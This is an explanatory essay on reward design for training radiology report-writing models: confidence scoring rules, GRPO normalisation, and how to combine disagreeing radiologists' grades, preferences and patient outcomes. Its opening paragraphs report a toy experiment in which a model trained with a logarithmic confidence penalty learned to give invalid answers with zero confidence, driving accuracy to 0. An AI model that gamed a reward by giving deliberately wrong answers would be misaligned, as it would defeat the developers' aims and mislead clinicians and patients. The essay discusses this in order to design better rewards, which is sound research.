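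Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained only the confidence numbers and left the report text alone. This was wise, because using the logarithmic score to train answers too can severely reduce accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a toy task in which the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty for misstated confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4%.

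If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the Brier version gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher average reward. The logarithmic version gives a negative average reward when p is below about 65%, so on hard questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores exactly zero.

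Even the Brier version has problems with medical images. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, found that models trained to state their confidence gave mostly extreme values when answering questions about scans. They also swapped in another patient's image that made a correct answer wrong. The two models trained with the Brier version scored about 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means confidence didn't respond to the swap and 1 means it always fell. A separate small program that read confidence from the model's internal states scored about 0.8 on the dataset used for training, but did worse on other datasets. Xie and colleagues tested only short answers and leave report generation open.

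GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute to the extreme values. Suppose half the drafts in a group state 60% for the effusion and half state 80%, and the reward uses the label of one reader picked at random. If 67% of the readers saw the effusion, 60% is the better answer. But after the division, the 80% drafts get +1 when the chosen reader saw the effusion (two-thirds of the time) and −1 otherwise. They average +1/3, so training pushes the model towards 80% and, by the same logic, on towards 100%.

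If the reward instead compares q with the share, the 60% drafts are always closer and get the +1. This is a practical reason to collect several readings of each training image. The choice matters less in ordinary supervised training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that sampling one annotator's label at a time has, on average, the same target as using the full distribution, but with more noise.

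Suitable datasets exist, but they have few readers per image. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) uses VinDr-CXR, a public dataset in which three radiologists independently marked each of 15,000 chest X-rays. The CheXthought images with more than one reading have about two on average, so for most of them the share of readers who report a finding can only be 0, a half or 1.

### Training on every reader's label

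The clearest evidence for keeping all the labels comes from pathology. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) had three pathologists outline tissue patterns on each of 1,015 images of prostate tissue. They trained some models on the majority label for each pixel and others on the full distribution of labels, then scored them on the three broader cancer grades to which the patterns belong. For one type of model, the version trained on distributions had an average overlap of 0.625 with the pathologists' outlines, compared with 0.168 for the version trained on majority labels (1 would be perfect).

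This is partly because majority voting left no label for the 14% of relevant pixels where all three pathologists disagreed. When the models learned the broad grades directly, the two kinds of label worked about equally well, and pathologists mostly agreed on those grades. Keeping the distribution of readers' labels therefore seems most useful for the findings on which readers disagree most, which for chest X-rays would be atelectasis or pneumonia more than effusion. But outlining tissue is a different task from writing a report, so the gain may not carry over.

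### Six grades for one omission

Suppose a draft leaves out a finding and six radiologists grade the omission 2a, 2a, 2b, 2b, 3b and 3b. A majority vote on the full grades is a three-way tie. The numbers record blame, though, so a reward should use only the letters. Two readers think the omission unlikely to matter and four think it likely to. With the earlier illustrative penalties of 1 for an "a" and 10 for a "b", three possible rules give:

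- **Majority vote:** 10, because most readers chose "b".
- **Mean:** (2 × 1 + 4 × 10)/6 = 7.
- **Most worried third:** 10, the average of the two highest penalties.

The majority and the cautious rule agree here, but they come apart when fewer readers are worried. The table also shows, in brackets, the probability above which a model should report the finding if a false report costs 2 points:

| Readers who chose "b" | Majority vote | Mean | Most worried third |
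|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 1 (67%) | 2.5 (44%) | 5.5 (27%) |
| 2 of 6 | 1 (67%) | 4 (33%) | 10 (17%) |
| 4 of 6, as above | 10 (17%) | 7 (22%) | 10 (17%) |

Majority voting trains the model to treat an omission as harmless if two of six radiologists are worried about it and as fully serious if four are. With the mean grade, each worried radiologist adds 1.5 points, which is right if each grade is an equally good estimate of the harm. The cautious rule trains the model to report anything that a sizeable minority would worry about, but also leads to more invented findings.

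The cautious rule is also the most sensitive to noisy grades, which is a serious drawback because radiologists agree poorly on them. Suppose each of six readers has a 20% chance of wrongly grading a harmless omission "b". At least two will do so in 34% of cases, and the omission then gets the full penalty of 10. At least four will do so in only 2% of cases. But if each reader has only a 60% chance of recognising a serious omission, at least four will recognise it in just 54% of cases, and at least two in 96%. The mean is a sensible default, with the cautious rule reserved for the few findings that can kill within hours.

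A developer should store all six grades, because they may form two distinct groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that people who rate general text often fall into clusters instead of scattering around an average, and trains a reward model to predict the whole distribution. If two radiologists picture a frail patient and four a healthy one, an average penalty suits neither patient. Telling the readers more about the patient would be better than averaging their grades. A two-letter grade has too few levels to show much of this division, but a four-level scale such as CRIMSON's could.

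All these penalties assume that training preserves their size, so standard GRPO would need one of the changes described in the previous section.

### Differences of style and near ties

Some disagreement shouldn't affect the reward. Baharoon and colleagues gave expected or benign findings no weight in CRIMSON because whether to mention them is largely a matter of style.

There is decent evidence that this makes a score more stable. Jeong and colleagues rewrote reference reports in different styles, and radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewrites they checked kept the clinical meaning. The rewriting shifted models' average scores least under CRIMSON (0.083 on a summary measure of the shift), more under GREEN (0.245) and most under RadGraph F1 (0.741). In one case, condensing the normal findings in the reference cut a draft's GREEN score from 0.833 to 0.

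A developer risks mistaking a missed finding for a difference of style, but can check by asking the readers who left the finding out whether they can see it. If they can see it but think it not worth mentioning, the difference is one of style. With only one reference report, the developer can't tell why a finding is missing, so *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) treats findings that the reference doesn't mention as unlabelled, not as absent.

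Reports of nearly equal quality need similar care. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), a radiologist compared two models' reports on 100 X-rays, preferring the new model's in 33 cases and the old model's in 7, with 60 ties. Forcing a choice would have added 60 nearly random labels. LLM judges also struggle with such cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that automatic ratings of general text agreed less with human ratings when answers were similar in quality or when the 25 people rating each example disagreed.

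A developer could treat rewards within a small margin as equal before GRPO compares them. Baharoon and colleagues used a margin of 0.01 when testing whether CRIMSON recognised equivalent reports. At that margin, the four drafts in the previous section whose rewards differed by at most 0.01 would have no effect on the model. This method also appears to be untested for report-writing models.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a related step for training with two LLM judges. If the judges strongly disagree about an output, it receives the average reward of its group and so has no influence on training. This is reasonable when they disagree about style but could be dangerous when they disagree about severity, because a possible emergency would then drop out of training.

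### Preferences instead of grades

Asking radiologists which of two reports they prefer removes some of the disagreement caused by differences in strictness. If a lenient reader grades the two reports 4 and 5 out of 5 and a strict reader grades them 2 and 3, both still prefer the second report.

The two reports being compared should describe the same X-ray, so that differences between cases don't affect the comparison. When *RadRef* (2026) pooled ReXVal reports on different patients, it found a correlation of 0.546 between a report's length and the number of errors radiologists counted. Some of that correlation may exist only because complicated cases have longer reports and more errors.

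A preference for one report over another doesn't show how much better it is, so it can't set a reporting threshold. Preferences are therefore better suited to choosing between acceptable drafts than to setting the penalty for a missed pneumothorax.

There is little evidence from real radiologists. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) trained a report-writing model to follow different preferences, but it simulated radiologists' preferences with automatic scores. The RadPref comparisons came from radiologists, but according to Corbière and colleagues, every released pair compares a MedGemma report with a GPT report. Eight drafts from one model would usually be more alike, so radiologists might agree less about which is better.

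### Allowing for strict and lenient readers

Readers differ in strictness even in clinical trials with written criteria. *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* (Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues, 2026) used MRI scans of the joints at the base of the spine. In one trial, three expert readers marked fatty lesions in 70%, 42% and 91% of roughly 12,000 regions. All three agreed on only about half of the regions.

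Jamaludin and colleagues trained their model on repeated readings from another trial, where two readers had graded scans in up to three separate sessions. The model first makes a shared prediction, then adjusts it with a small set of numbers for each reader and session to predict what that reader would have marked. The model can then learn about the scan from a strict reader's labels without its shared prediction becoming equally strict. For five kinds of lesion, the model scored a region with the lesion above one without it between 85% and 99% of the time. But this result covers only regions where the readers agreed, and the study does not isolate how much the adjustment for each reader helped.

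A similar adjustment would work for severity grades. Suppose 30% of omissions are truly serious. A strict reader gives a "b" to 95% of the serious ones and 80% of the others, while a lenient reader gives it to 60% and 5%. By Bayes' theorem, a "b" raises the probability that the omission is serious to only 34% if it comes from the strict reader, but to 84% if it comes from the lenient one. A developer can estimate such rates only if readers grade some of the same cases. Estimating them also usually means treating the group as correct, so a strict reader who is right would look like one who exaggerates.

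Äijö and colleagues' Bayesian method, from the 2024 simulation described earlier, is simpler because it models the reviewers as a group. Three reviewers first read each of 300 scans to estimate how often each kind of discrepancy is a real error. After that, each scan needs only one reviewer, and each discrepancy counts as a probability of error. The simulated radiologists had a true error rate of 17%. The method's estimates were typically off by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 when every discrepancy counted as an error. If a single radiologist's correction has a 60% chance of being right, a reward could apply 60% of the penalty. Nobody appears to have trained a report-writing model this way.

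### Adjudication for disputed serious cases

Extra readers are expensive, so they should be reserved for disagreements that could affect the patient. A simple rule would be to call in another radiologist whenever one reader gives an "a" and another a "b" for an urgent finding.

Jeong and colleagues had radiologists check in stages whether 480 rewritten reports were clinically equivalent to the originals. Two radiologists judged each pair of reports, a third joined if they disagreed, and if all three differed, a fourth decided. Going by the published counts, this took about 1,120 judgements, compared with 1,440 if three radiologists had judged every pair. Software might eventually help select the cases that need extra readers. *Deep Learning Quality Control for RECIST-Oriented Assessment* describes a model that predicts which CT lesions readers will measure differently, but calls its evidence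 preliminary.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might decide differently. In the six-reader example, an adjudicator's "b" would count as a seventh grade and raise the mean penalty from 7 to 7.4, instead of replacing the other six grades.

Elangovan and colleagues also show why developers should report results separately for disputed and undisputed cases. They compared models and three radiologists with the majority view of five others on 500 chest X-rays. When the five agreed about whether an X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube, the radiologists scored an F1 of 0.98, more than 22 points ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. When the five split three to two, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 and the models did slightly better. A test with many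 disputed cases can therefore make a weak model look as good as a radiologist.

### When the minority is right

If one radiologist in six spots an early cancer, averaging lets the other five outvote the only correct reading. A similar problem affected the rarest patterns in Mittmann and colleagues' data, including comedonecrosis, a sign of aggressive cancer. For 88–95% of the pixels labelled with these patterns, only one pathologist had applied the label. The model gave the patterns some probability but never ranked them first.

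A low reporting threshold solves part of the problem. If one reader in six sees a tension pneumothorax, a model trained on the full distribution should give it a probability of about 17%, well above the 5% threshold. The model omits the minority view only if it reports just its most likely answer.

Later evidence can settle some of the other cases. Suppose that one reader in six marks a faint shadow in each of 100 patients, and follow-up scans or biopsies find cancer there in 40 of them. These outcomes would show that the lone readers deserved more weight than their share of the vote. Training on the readers' votes would teach the model to report a 17% chance of cancer, while training on the outcomes would teach it to report 40%.

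When outcomes are used as labels, a proper scoring rule removes most of the incentive to guess at cancers that are invisible on the earlier image. If 2% of normal-looking X-rays later turn out to come from patients who already had cancer, the model scores best by giving every normal-looking X-ray a 2% probability of cancer, which is below most reporting thresholds.

Outcomes are missing for most patients. Doctors usually order a follow-up scan or biopsy because someone was already worried, so a model trained only on patients with known outcomes would overestimate the risk in everyone else. Developers could reduce this bias by using data from screening programmes, which invite people back whatever the first image showed.

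Patient outcomes are less useful for grading the severity of an error. The same missed nodule may harm one patient and not another. The penalty should therefore reflect the average harm across many similar patients, and estimating that takes far more follow-up data than confirming that one nodule was there.
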